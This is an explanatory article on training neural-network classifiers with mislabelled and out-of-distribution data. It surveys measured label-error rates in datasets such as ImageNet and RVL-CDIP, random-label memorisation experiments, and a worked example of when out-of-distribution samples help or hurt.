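# Training neural networks on contaminated data: augmentation, reweighting and removal of bad samples

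## Contaminated training data and the three remedies

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks. They learn from a training set, which is a large collection of samples, each an input paired with a label. The target distribution is the mix of inputs and labels that the network will encounter in use, and a training sample from anywhere else is out-of-distribution (OOD). A training set is contaminated when some of its samples have wrong labels or are OOD.

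Someone with such a dataset has roughly three options. They can augment the data by showing the network randomly cropped and flipped versions of every picture. They can remove the bad samples or correct their labels. Or they can keep the bad samples and give them less weight in training. Which options are available depends mostly on whether anyone knows which samples are bad.

### What training does with a bad sample

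A network contains a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function measures how far the network's output for a sample lies from that sample's label, and training changes the weights in small steps so that the average loss falls. For a pool of n target samples and m OOD samples, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, write that average as

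(1 / (n + m)) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where h is the network, xᵢ an input and yᵢ its label. Nothing in the expression records where a sample came from or how carefully anybody labelled it. Good and bad samples all get the same factor, 1/(n + m).

Samples whose losses are multiplied by the same factor can still change the network by very different amounts. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. Suppose a partly trained network gives a photograph of a cat 98% for "cat" and 2% for "dog". The loss is about 0.02 if the photograph is labelled "cat", but about 3.9, nearly two hundred times as much, if it is labelled "dog". So the better the network already recognises cats, the more a mislabelled cat pushes its weights in the wrong direction.

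Training lowers the average loss on the training set, but the goal is a low target error, which is the expected error on new samples from the target distribution. According to learning theory, when all the training samples come from that distribution, the gap between the training loss and the target error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so four times the data halves it. If enough of the training set is contaminated with samples from elsewhere, the training loss can be tiny while the target error stays high.

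A network overfits when it does well on the training samples and noticeably worse on new ones. It memorises when it fits individual samples, including their wrong labels, without learning a rule that works on new samples. Deep networks have enough weights to memorise even random labels.

A model can also learn a rule from wrong labels if they follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 document categories. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 of the pages, usually on a placeholder sheet with no document on it, and 375 of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 test pages containing the phrase as advertisements, including 11 that are labeled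 as something else.

### Kinds of contamination

A cat labelled "dog" is an example of label noise, where the label is wrong but the true class is one of the dataset's classes. The noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong. The way errors spread across the classes also matters, and researchers distinguish several patterns. Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes, so with K classes and noise rate η, each wrong class receives a share η/(K − 1) of the true class's examples. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, 60% of cats keep their label and each of the nine wrong classes gets about 4.4% of them, so "cat" is still by far the most common label for a cat.

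Under asymmetric noise, the errors concentrate on similar classes. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) uses a typical recipe for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. At the same 40% rate, a cat is labeled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%, a much thinner majority. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) describes the difference in terms of the training loss. The expected loss on noisy data has one part scored against the true label and another scored against the wrong labels, and the noise pattern determines how the second part is spread over the classes.

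Instance-dependent noise varies with the individual input. A photo of a cat half hidden behind a curtain is more likely to be mislabeled than a photo of one in plain view, even though both belong to the same class.

A rotated photograph or a pencil sketch of a cat can be correctly labelled "cat" and still contaminate the training set of a network that will only have to classify upright photographs. De Silva and colleagues made out-of-distribution (OOD) samples of this sort by rotating pictures of birds and cats, blurring pictures of frogs and horses, and mixing sketches into photographs of dogs, elephants and horses. Samples can also become OOD over time; they point out that a typical laptop of 1992 looks very different from one of 2022. Whether such a sample counts as contamination depends on what the network will be used for. In a dataset for an app that recognises drawings, the sketch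 would belong and the photograph might not.

Finally, a lorry may turn up under the label "cat" in a dataset whose only classes are cats and dogs. This is open-set noise, which *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) defines as a sample whose true class lies outside the label set. It is both OOD and mislabelled, and no correction of the label can repair it, since the list has no right answer to offer. (Papers on images from the web often call this simply "out-of-distribution noise" and use "in-distribution noise" for the cat labelled "dog".)

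Contamination can be accidental, as when annotators make mistakes, instructions leave a class boundary unclear, or a search engine returns the wrong picture. It can also be deliberate. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters samples to make the network fail in a chosen way, and usually tries to make them hard to spot. The subject here is accidental contamination, which may be hard to find even though nobody is hiding it.

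### How common wrong labels are

The best-known audit is by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each of ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio, they used a model's predictions to flag labels that might be wrong. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged sample, or each one in a random subset for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels they checked were wrong. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of quick doodles, with an average of at least 3.3%. The average is a lower bound because nobody checked the labels that the model didn't flag.

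ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many labeling errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 5.83% of its validation images are mislabeled. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 of those images from scratch, drawing a box around each prominent object, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from several classes. This complicates any count of errors, because the original format allows only one label per image, often determined by the search query that retrieved it.

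The error rate depends on what the auditor counts as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared the new annotations with an older relabelling of the same images, in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. After setting aside uncertain cases, he found that 11.1% of labels were wrong by the new annotations and 15.7% by the older ones. The two sets of annotations disagree about whether the label is right for 14% of the images, which is about as large as the error rate itself. The estimates are closer for easier data such as the CIFAR-10 test set, where Guo counts 0.8% of labels as wrong by the vote of about 50 people per image, against 0.54% in the 2021 audit.

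These rates are for test and validation images, but the training images matter more to someone training a network, and hardly anyone has checked those by hand at this scale. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of earlier audits, gives an indirect figure for ImageNet. In cross-validation, a model's predictions agreed with about 90% of the training labels. This doesn't mean that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the model also makes mistakes and may have learned some of the annotators' habits.

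The tobacco documents are the main exception. Seven volunteer students worked through all 400,000 pages, 320,000 of them training samples, over about two years. Larson and Leach found that 10.5% of all labels were wrong or ambiguous, with almost exactly the same share in the training part. The rate varies widely by document type, with bad labels on only 1.5% of the résumés but 31% of the letters. The errors also run in particular directions. Of the "letters" that received a new label, 84% turned out to be memos. Symmetric noise, the easiest kind to simulate in an experiment, has no such pattern.

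Unchecked web data is dirtier, and its errors are mostly of a different kind. WebVision's makers gathered its 2.4 million images by typing the ImageNet class names into search engines. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, drew three random samples of 2,000 images from the first 50 classes and sorted them by hand. About 70% had correct labels. Most of the rest showed things that belong to none of the classes. The table compares these figures with those for ImageNet and the tobacco documents.

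| Dataset | Wrong label, another class is right | No class fits | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, validation images | 8.3% | 3.8% | Volkov and colleagues |
| RVL-CDIP, all pages (a further 1.5% fit two or more categories) | 3.8% | 5.2% | Larson and Leach |
| WebVision, first 50 classes | 5.3% | 24.4% | Albert and colleagues |

In all three datasets, a substantial share of the bad samples fit none of the available classes, so they have no correct label. Clothing1M, another popular web collection, is an exception. According to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022), its mislabeled images all belong to other classes in the dataset. Still, wrong images from the web tend to differ from simulated errors. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), which drew on some 800,000 human judgements of web images, describes them as more similar to the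 correct images than simulated errors are, varying from one image to the next, and often coming from outside the class list.

Training data for object detectors, which have to find and name every object in a picture, can also leave objects unlabeled. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four standard datasets and found wrong class names on only 0.1% to 2.6% of the originally labeled objects. Unlabeled objects were far more common, and in KITTI, a set of street scenes, their number equaled 57% of the number originally labeled. Many of these are tiny or lie in regions the first annotators deliberately skipped. KITTI's figure dropped to 2.4% when the count included only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed.

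For text, the range is wider still. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares a classic set of news articles, in which annotators had marked the names of people, places and organisations, with a corrected version, and finds 1.2% of the word labels wrong. That average includes many easy labels, because most words in a news article are not names. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had an ensemble of language models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets on whether one text is faithful to another. Two experts settled every disagreement with the original labels, and between 6.2% and 21.2% of those labels turned out to be wrong. The samples are small, so the true rates could be a good deal lower (the lower bounds for the full datasets run from 3.0% to 15.8%), but the method also missed any error that the models shared with the original annotators.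 The worst rates come from translating English sentences into formal logic, which is hard for people too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the examples from each of two datasets (275 examples from one and 100 from the other).

Machine-generated labels are not necessarily worse than this. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an automatic pipeline for describing shop products got 946 of 12,726 labels (7.4%) wrong. Strict control over data collection can nearly eliminate errors. A hand check of 63,936 images in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset with strict rules for sourcing and photographing its objects, found 25 bad ones (0.04%).

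Some published figures are less reliable because no person has confirmed the errors they count. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 22% "potential mislabels" in one set of phishing emails and 17% in the Enron spam collection, but these are samples on which a single model confidently disagreed with the label. In the 2021 audit, about half of such suspected errors were false alarms.

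Datasets commonly have a few per cent of wrong labels, and ten per cent is not rare, even in benchmarks that thousands of people have used. The rates vary too much between datasets to estimate one dataset's rate from another's.

### What each remedy has to know

Standard augmentation requires no knowledge of the individual samples. Each time a picture comes up in training, the software pads its edges, cuts out a randomly placed window of the original size, and mirrors the result half of the time, leaving the label unchanged. The network rarely sees exactly the same pixels twice, which makes it harder to memorise individual pictures and encourages it to rely on features that survive a shift or a flip. But augmentation, like the average loss, doesn't distinguish good samples from bad ones. A cat labelled "dog" keeps that label after cropping and flipping, and a picture of a lorry still shows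 a lorry.

Removal needs a list of the bad samples. People can make one by checking every sample, which takes the kind of effort the tobacco documents required, or by checking only the candidates a model suggests. The model's suggestions can also be used unchecked, false alarms included. Relabelling also requires someone to supply the right label, and for open-set noise there is none. A search for wrong labels would not be expected to flag OOD samples with correct labels, such as a properly labelled sketch. De Silva and colleagues describe finding outliers in complex data such as images, before any training, as a largely unsolved problem. They also show that a modest number of OOD samples can lower the target error, so even with a perfect list, it may be better to keep some of the samples on it.

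Reweighting keeps the bad samples but multiplies their loss by a smaller factor. In the version that De Silva and colleagues study, training minimises alpha times the average loss on target samples plus (1 − alpha) times the average loss on OOD samples, so setting alpha to 1 amounts to removal. Computing the two averages requires a list of which samples are OOD, as removal does. Some methods instead estimate the weights from the network's behaviour during training. With a fixed alpha, such as one half, the list is enough, but choosing the best alpha also requires a held-out set of clean target samples on which to compare the candidates. De Silva and colleagues state that the difficulty of meeting both requirements limits the practical use of their method.

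Tuned reweighting needs a held-out set of samples that somebody has checked by hand, even if the set is small. A random tenth of the data is not enough, because it will be about as contaminated as the rest. In the tobacco documents, Larson and Leach found the same mistakes, in the same direction, in the training, validation and test sets. Tuning the weight on such a validation set would favour a network that classifies memos as letters.

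## How much harm mislabelled samples do

Wrong labels can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on more than the noise rate. Two well-known experiments produced sound results that seem to contradict each other. In one, networks fitted a training set whose labels were entirely random, so they can evidently fit any wrong label. In the other, networks reached high accuracy with up to 100 random labels for every correct one. Reconciling these results also explains why some kinds of label error are much worse than others.

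### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10's training set of 50,000 photographs with a random one, which left no rule linking pictures to labels. A small version of Inception, a standard image network, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, with the same settings as for the true labels. On test images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. They repeated the experiment on ImageNet, with over a million pictures and random labels from 1,000 classes. The network got 95.20% of the training labels right and 0.11% of the test labels.

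The random labels also took only modestly longer to fit than the true ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random pixels, the networks began to fit them sooner than they had fitted photographs with random labels, possibly because two random images differ more than two photographs of cats do and are therefore easier to label differently.

A network can fit random labels because it has so many weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n samples, where d is the number of values in each input. For CIFAR-10, with pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to about 102,000 weights, and their small Inception network has 1.65 million. The proof only establishes that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training found them in the experiments. Weight decay, which penalises large weights,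 and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, are common measures against overfitting, but a network trained with both on ImageNet still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks were trained first on random labels and then on new images, and the earlier training helped in some settings and hurt in others.

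Zhang and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, in which only part of CIFAR-10 had random labels, and varied the size of that part. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, including the wrong labels. Yet the test error rose gradually with the share of random labels, and reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing, only as that share approached 100%. So a network can memorise every wrong label in its training set and still classify many new pictures correctly.

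### Learning when most labels are wrong

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept all the correctly labelled samples and added randomly labelled ones. For every correct sample they added α samples with a label drawn at random from all the classes. Some of the random labels are right by luck, so at α = 100 on MNIST, 11 labels in 101 are correct, against 10.1 for pure chance. The table gives the highest noise level they tried on each dataset, with the accuracy on clean test images. (The shares follow from α and the number of classes.)

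| Dataset | Random labels per correct one | Share of the true label | Share of each wrong label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | over 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

These results come from the best of several networks, and the contamination tested was milder than most real contamination. Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of correct samples constant as they added mislabelled ones, whereas in a real dataset of fixed size, every wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct samples does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

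*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) lists an accuracy of 53.8% for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, where wrong labels replaced right ones. That training set has at most about 14,000 correct labels. The CIFAR-10 training set that gave over 85% accuracy has a similar proportion of wrong labels but at least 50,000 correct ones. The networks differ too, so the number of correct labels may not account for the whole gap.

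The added samples were also copies of the same pictures. At α = 100, a picture of a seven appears once with the label "7" and about 100 more times with random labels. No network can memorise contradictory labels for one picture, so the best it can do is predict the mix, in which "7" is slightly more common than any other label. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a check with 2,500 correct MNIST samples and wrong labels on new pictures, and got essentially the same results. This is only partly reassuring, because MNIST is very easy and its 60,000 training images allow at most 23 new pictures per correct sample.

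### When the true label stays the most common

Suppose a network can't distinguish one picture of a cat from another and learns only how often each label occurs on such pictures. Its average cross-entropy loss on them is lowest when its predicted probabilities equal those frequencies. The network then predicts the most probable class, so it classifies cats correctly whenever "cat" is their most common label, even by a small margin.

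With K classes and symmetric noise at rate η, the true label is ahead if its share exceeds that of each wrong label:

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 90% for ten classes and 99% for 100 classes. At a noise rate of 80% with ten classes, 20% of the samples in each class keep their true label, and 8.9% end up with each of the other labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, so about 1,000 would still be labelled "cat", and only about 444 would be labelled "dog".

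The commonly cited limit of 50% is correct for two classes, where (K − 1)/K is one half. It is also correct for any number of classes if all the errors go to one fixed wrong class, because that class gets the full share η and overtakes the true label at 50%. For symmetric noise with ten classes, the limit is 90%. Zheng and Teng (2026) write in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, a preprint under review, that successful learning is generally expected only below a noise rate of 0.5, and they single out earlier experiments in which augmentation helped considerably at 0.8. For symmetric noise with ten classes, the counting argument explains much of this result, since 0.8 is below the limit. It wouldn't explain the result if all the errors went to one class, because 80% of the samples in the affected classes would then have the same wrong label.

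Zheng and Teng also prove an upper bound on the loss under gradient descent. Mislabelling adds a term to this bound that is proportional to the noise rate and to the average distance between the wrong and right labels. The proof assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which deep networks don't have. In the usual encoding of classes, every wrong label is equally far from the right one, so the bound is the same whether the errors spread over nine classes or all go to one, even though this can determine whether the true label remains the most common.

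The meaning of "80% noise" also varies between papers. Under the definition above, 80% of the labels are wrong. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, select 80% of the samples and give each a new label drawn at random from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes, 28% of the samples then have their true label and 8% have each of the other nine, so only 72% of the labels are wrong. For CIFAR-10, *Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels* (Xu, Quek and Chong, 2021) multiplies the share of redrawn labels by 0.9 to get the share that are wrong.

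The two definitions differ most at high noise rates. Liu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 42.7% for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at "90%" symmetric noise. If 90% of the labels were wrong, each class of image would have all ten labels in equal proportion, and no method could do better than guessing. The figure makes sense only under the second definition, where 19% of the images in each class have the true label and 9% have each of the others.

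A smaller lead also takes more data to detect. In an opinion poll, the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead takes four times as many people. In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, which added α random labels for each correct one, the true label's lead is 1/(1 + α). Going from α = 10 to α = 50 shrinks the lead by a factor of about 4.6, so the training set should need to be about 21 times as large. They found that a network needs about 2,000 correct samples to reach 90% on MNIST at α = 10, and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, that is 22,000 samples and 510,000, or 23 times as many. These are rounded figures for one easy dataset, but their agreement with the predicted increase suggests that the network was doing something like counting labels.

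Networks train on small batches of samples. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the effects of random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those of correct labels add up. On MNIST, larger batches did make the network more robust, and when they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall as α rose. Smaller training steps also worked better at higher noise levels.

### Shared patterns first, individual labels later

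Given enough training, a network can tell individual cat pictures apart, as the random-label experiment shows. The counting argument depends on the assumption that it can't. Whether the network learns the majority label or each picture's own label depends largely on how long it trains.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to between 20% and 80% of the samples. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. In another experiment, they trained a network for a single pass through the data and repeated this 100 times from different starting weights. With real data, the network classified the same images correctly in run after run, whereas with random data the images differed much less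 in how often it classified them correctly. This is what one would expect if the network first learns patterns that many images share, because some images fit such patterns better than others, and random data has few patterns.

Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the pictures. At first the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, but later it predicted their wrong labels instead.

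With cross-entropy loss, each sample pulls on a class's output with a strength equal to the difference between the probability the network gives that class and the target value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from dogs with 10% of the labels wrong. Before training, it gives every cat a probability of about 50% for "cat", so each correct label pulls this up and each wrong one pulls it down with the same strength, about 0.5. Because nine labels in ten are correct, the upward pulls outweigh the downward ones and the network learns to recognise cats.

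Once the network gives pictures of cats a 98% probability of being cats, each correct label pulls with a strength of only 0.02 and each wrong one with 0.98. Although correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, the total pull of the wrong labels is 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, against 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the correct ones. If all the cats looked identical, training would settle at 90%, where the two pulls balance. But real pictures differ in details, such as a particular sofa in the background, and the network can use the sofa to move one mislabelled cat towards "dog" without changing its predictions for the other cats.

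Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier trained on two high-dimensional clouds of points. Early in training, the weights move mainly along the line joining the centres of the clouds, which separates the classes correctly. Later they move in perpendicular directions, which are numerous enough for the classifier to memorise every wrong label. The theorem requires compact clouds and slightly fewer dimensions than samples. For deep networks, they show that a wrong label enters the gradient in the same way, but the rest of their evidence is experimental.

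Stopping early can therefore avoid some of the harm. The delay also helps some methods find mislabelled samples, because the loss on those samples stays high for longer. But stopping early doesn't prevent all the damage, as Arpit and colleagues found that both peak and final accuracy were lower on noisier data. It also seems to help only when there is something harmful to memorise. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, Zhang and colleagues saw no potential gain from stopping early.

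Dropout can also delay memorisation, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. In experiments by Arpit and colleagues, dropout was the most effective of several techniques at limiting how well a network fitted random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. However, an ImageNet network trained with dropout still fitted 91.18% of its random labels.

### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predicts well on new samples. Whether it is benign depends on what the model does near a mislabelled sample. Suppose a cat in the training set is labelled "dog". If the network answers "dog" only for that picture and ones almost identical to it, hardly any new pictures will be affected. More will be misclassified if it answers "dog" for every cat that looks more like this one than like any other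 in the training set.

The second case is easy to work out for a program that gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If similar pictures nearly always belong to the same class and the errors are random, the program copies wrong labels at the rate they occur in the training data. With 40% wrong labels, its accuracy is about 60%, even though the true label is still the most common one in each class. If overfitting were perfectly benign, the same noise rate would leave accuracy almost unchanged.

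Image networks don't reach that ideal. In the experiment with partly random labels, the test error rose steadily with the noise while the training error stayed at zero. Larger networks sometimes do better, even though they have more room to memorise. With 100 random labels per correct one on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues got 91% from a four-layer convolutional network but only about 40% from a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights. Arpit and colleagues also found that noisy versions of MNIST need a larger network than the clean one. They suggest that the extra capacity lets the network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the good samples. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, however, they saw no relationship between size and accuracy, so using a larger network doesn't reliably help.

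Theorists still don't agree on an explanation. In the traditional account, a model does well on new samples if it belongs to a simple class of models, one that can't fit arbitrary data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits the random-label experiment and concludes that this account fails, because networks that can fit random labels don't form a simple class and yet generalise well. The experimental result has held up for almost ten years, but no accepted theory predicts how much harm a given set of wrong labels will do.

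### Errors that follow a pattern

Asymmetric noise reduces the true label's lead much faster than symmetric noise does. The effect appears in the accuracies Liu and colleagues list for ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At 20% noise, the two kinds are about equally harmful, with accuracies of 58.7% for symmetric noise and 59.2% for asymmetric noise. At 40%, asymmetric noise is more harmful, with an accuracy of 42.7% compared with 48.2% for symmetric noise.

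On CIFAR-10, the stated rates of asymmetric and symmetric noise aren't comparable, which probably makes the difference in harm look smaller than it is. The usual recipe for asymmetric noise relabels pictures in only five of the ten classes, so a stated rate of 40% means that 20% of all labels are wrong, as Xu and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues, who cite the same kind of recipe, report 80.1% accuracy with asymmetric noise at a stated 40%. That figure should probably be compared with the 87.0% for symmetric noise at 20%.

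Concentrated errors can be no more harmful than scattered ones. Rolnick and colleagues added 20 noisy labels for each correct one on MNIST and gradually shifted them towards particular wrong classes. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the true one. With the full MNIST training set, this ratio gives over a million samples, enough for the true label's lead to be detectable even when it is narrow. On a smaller or harder dataset, the same lead might not be enough.

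Instance-dependent noise can make the wrong label the most common one for some pictures, even when the right label is the most common for the class as a whole. Suppose that 10% of the cats in a dataset are black, and that annotators labelled every black cat "dog". The noise rate among cats is 10%, and "cat" is still by far their most common label, but a network that can distinguish black cats from others will learn to call them dogs. If the same number of errors had been spread randomly across all the cats, a network that followed the majority label would lose no accuracy.

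A given number of wrong labels does the most harm when they make up slightly more than half the labels in each region they affect, since this is enough to change the majority label. With two classes, 10% wrong labels could then lead to wrong predictions for almost 20% of all pictures. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) focuses on how the harm depends on where the errors lie.

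The measures that help against random errors don't work here. More data of the same kind only makes the wrong majority clearer. Stopping training early doesn't help much either, because "black cats are dogs" is a pattern that many samples share, and the network can learn it early. This happened in the tobacco documents, where every classifier took the placeholder pages for advertisements.

### Errors made by people

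Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 picture, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 picture. Having three answers per picture gave several versions of the CIFAR-10 labels with different noise rates, including a majority vote and a "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one.

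They then simulated errors with the same rates from class to class. If the workers had called a certain share of the deer "horse", the simulation did the same, but to deer picked at random. Any difference between the two must come from which pictures have the wrong labels. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy ordinary training lost compared with the original labels. (The losses for simulated errors follow from the gaps that Wei and colleagues report.)

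| Labels | Wrong labels | Loss with human errors | Loss with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three | 9.0% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per picture | 17.2% | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40.2% | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per picture | 40.2% | 21.2 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, human labelling errors do two to six times as much harm as simulated errors at the same rate. The ratio is largest for the majority-vote labels, whose noise rate is closest to that of many real datasets. Simulated errors alone would have suggested that 9% wrong labels are almost harmless. The "worst" labels are less realistic, since nobody would deliberately choose the wrong label out of three.

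Wei and colleagues also checked whether the errors depend on the picture. They sorted each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared how often the workers mislabelled each group and which wrong classes they chose. The groups differed far more than they would if the errors had fallen at random within each class. The network also became confident in wrong answers more readily when it trained on the human labels. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people mislabelling ambiguous or misleading pictures, where a wrong label is easier to fit.

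On CIFAR-100, human errors were only slightly more harmful than simulated ones, and both were very harmful. The gap may be small partly because each class has only 500 training pictures, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10, which makes any difference harder to detect. Some of the wrong labels are also defensible. For example, workers often labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man", when the official label is "flatfish".

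Another likely reason is that, for some classes, the errors make a wrong label the most common one. This happened with the workers' labels for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, and the simulated errors reproduce it, even though the overall noise rate of 40% is far below the 99% limit for symmetric noise with 100 classes.

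## How much harm out-of-distribution samples do

The same kind of OOD sample can help or hurt. De Silva and colleagues found that adding a few OOD samples to a small training set can lower the target error, while adding many can raise it above its starting value. A simple, exactly solvable example shows why.

### Two overlapping classes on a line

Suppose every input is a single number and there are two classes. In the target distribution, the lower class follows a bell curve centred at −μ and the upper class follows one centred at +μ, both with standard deviation σ. The OOD samples are correctly labelled, but their curves are shifted by Δ, to centres of Δ − μ and Δ + μ, as if they had been measured on a scale that reads Δ too high.

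The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which in this case averages the samples of each class and puts a threshold halfway between the two averages. Every input above the threshold is assigned to the upper class. The best threshold is 0. If we train on n target samples and m OOD samples, each set split evenly between the classes, without knowing which samples are OOD, the threshold will usually differ from 0, partly because of bias and partly because of variance.

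The bias comes from the shift. In each class, a share m/(n + m) of the samples sits Δ too high, which on average moves both class averages, and therefore the threshold, by that share of Δ:

bias = mΔ/(n + m)

The variance comes from the luck of the draw. Each class average covers (n + m)/2 samples, so its variance is 2σ²/(n + m). The threshold is the midpoint of two independent averages, which halves the figure:

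variance = σ²/(n + m)

Adding OOD samples pushes the bias up towards Δ and the variance down towards zero. The expected squared error of the threshold is the squared bias plus the variance. If r = m/(n + m) is the OOD share of the training set, this becomes

squared error = r²Δ² + σ²(1 − r)/n

When r is small, r² is much smaller still. An OOD share of 1% cuts the variance by 1%, but adds only a ten-thousandth of Δ² in squared bias. So the first few OOD samples are cheap, and each further one costs more than the last. Setting the derivative to zero puts the lowest squared error at

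r = σ²/(2nΔ²)

At exactly twice that share, the squared error is back where it was without any OOD samples. Beyond that point they do net harm.

### How deep the dip is

De Silva and colleagues use n = 100, μ = 5 and σ = 10. For a shift of Δ = 1.6, the formula gives a minimum at r = 19.5%, or about 24 OOD samples, and break-even at 39%, or about 64. Their figure marks the minimum at 28 samples, but recalculating the minimum from their expression for the target error also gives about 24. The curve is so flat there that the target error at 24 and 28 samples differs by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

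That expression averages over all the thresholds the classifier might end up with. With b for the bias, v for the variance and Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, it is

target error = ½ [Φ((b − μ)/√(σ² + v)) + Φ((−b − μ)/√(σ² + v))]

The table gives the results for two shifts (all of them calculated from this expression).

| OOD samples added to 100 target samples | Target error, Δ = 1.6 | Target error, Δ = 10 |
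|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.94% | 30.94% |
| 24 | 30.93% | 31.25% |
| 64 | 30.94% | 32.19% |
| 200 | 30.98% | 34.41% |
| no limit | 31.08% | 37.91% |

For the small shift, the dip in target error is tiny. The two classes overlap so much that even a perfect threshold misclassifies 30.85% of new samples. A threshold based on 100 target samples is only 0.09 points worse, so extra data could lower the error by at most 0.09 points, and the best number of OOD samples achieves about a tenth of that. De Silva and colleagues use this example to prove that, for some pairs of distributions, a few OOD samples lower the target error and more of them raise it. The theorem doesn't cover how common such pairs are or how much the error changes.

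With Δ = 10, the shifted lower class lies exactly on top of the target's upper class. The minimum is at half a sample and break-even is at one, so each OOD sample from the second onward makes the threshold worse. The harm is up to seven percentage points, far larger than the greatest benefit with the smaller shift.

The number of target samples matters as much as the shift. For Δ = 1.6, the best number of OOD samples hardly changes with the size of the dataset, from about 24 when n = 100 to about 20 when n = 1,000. But those samples reduce the squared error of the threshold by about 10% in the smaller dataset and only 1% in the larger one. With fewer than 20 target samples, every additional OOD sample helps, and with fewer than 39, no number of them makes the threshold worse than using none. Two hundred measurements from the faulty scale would improve the threshold if there were 15 good ones,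 but make it worse if there were 1,000.

De Silva and colleagues argue that the gap between the classifier's error and the best achievable error is what matters, and on a hard problem this gap can stay large even with a lot of data. They show a dip at n = 500 for classes that overlap more (μ = 6 and σ = 16).

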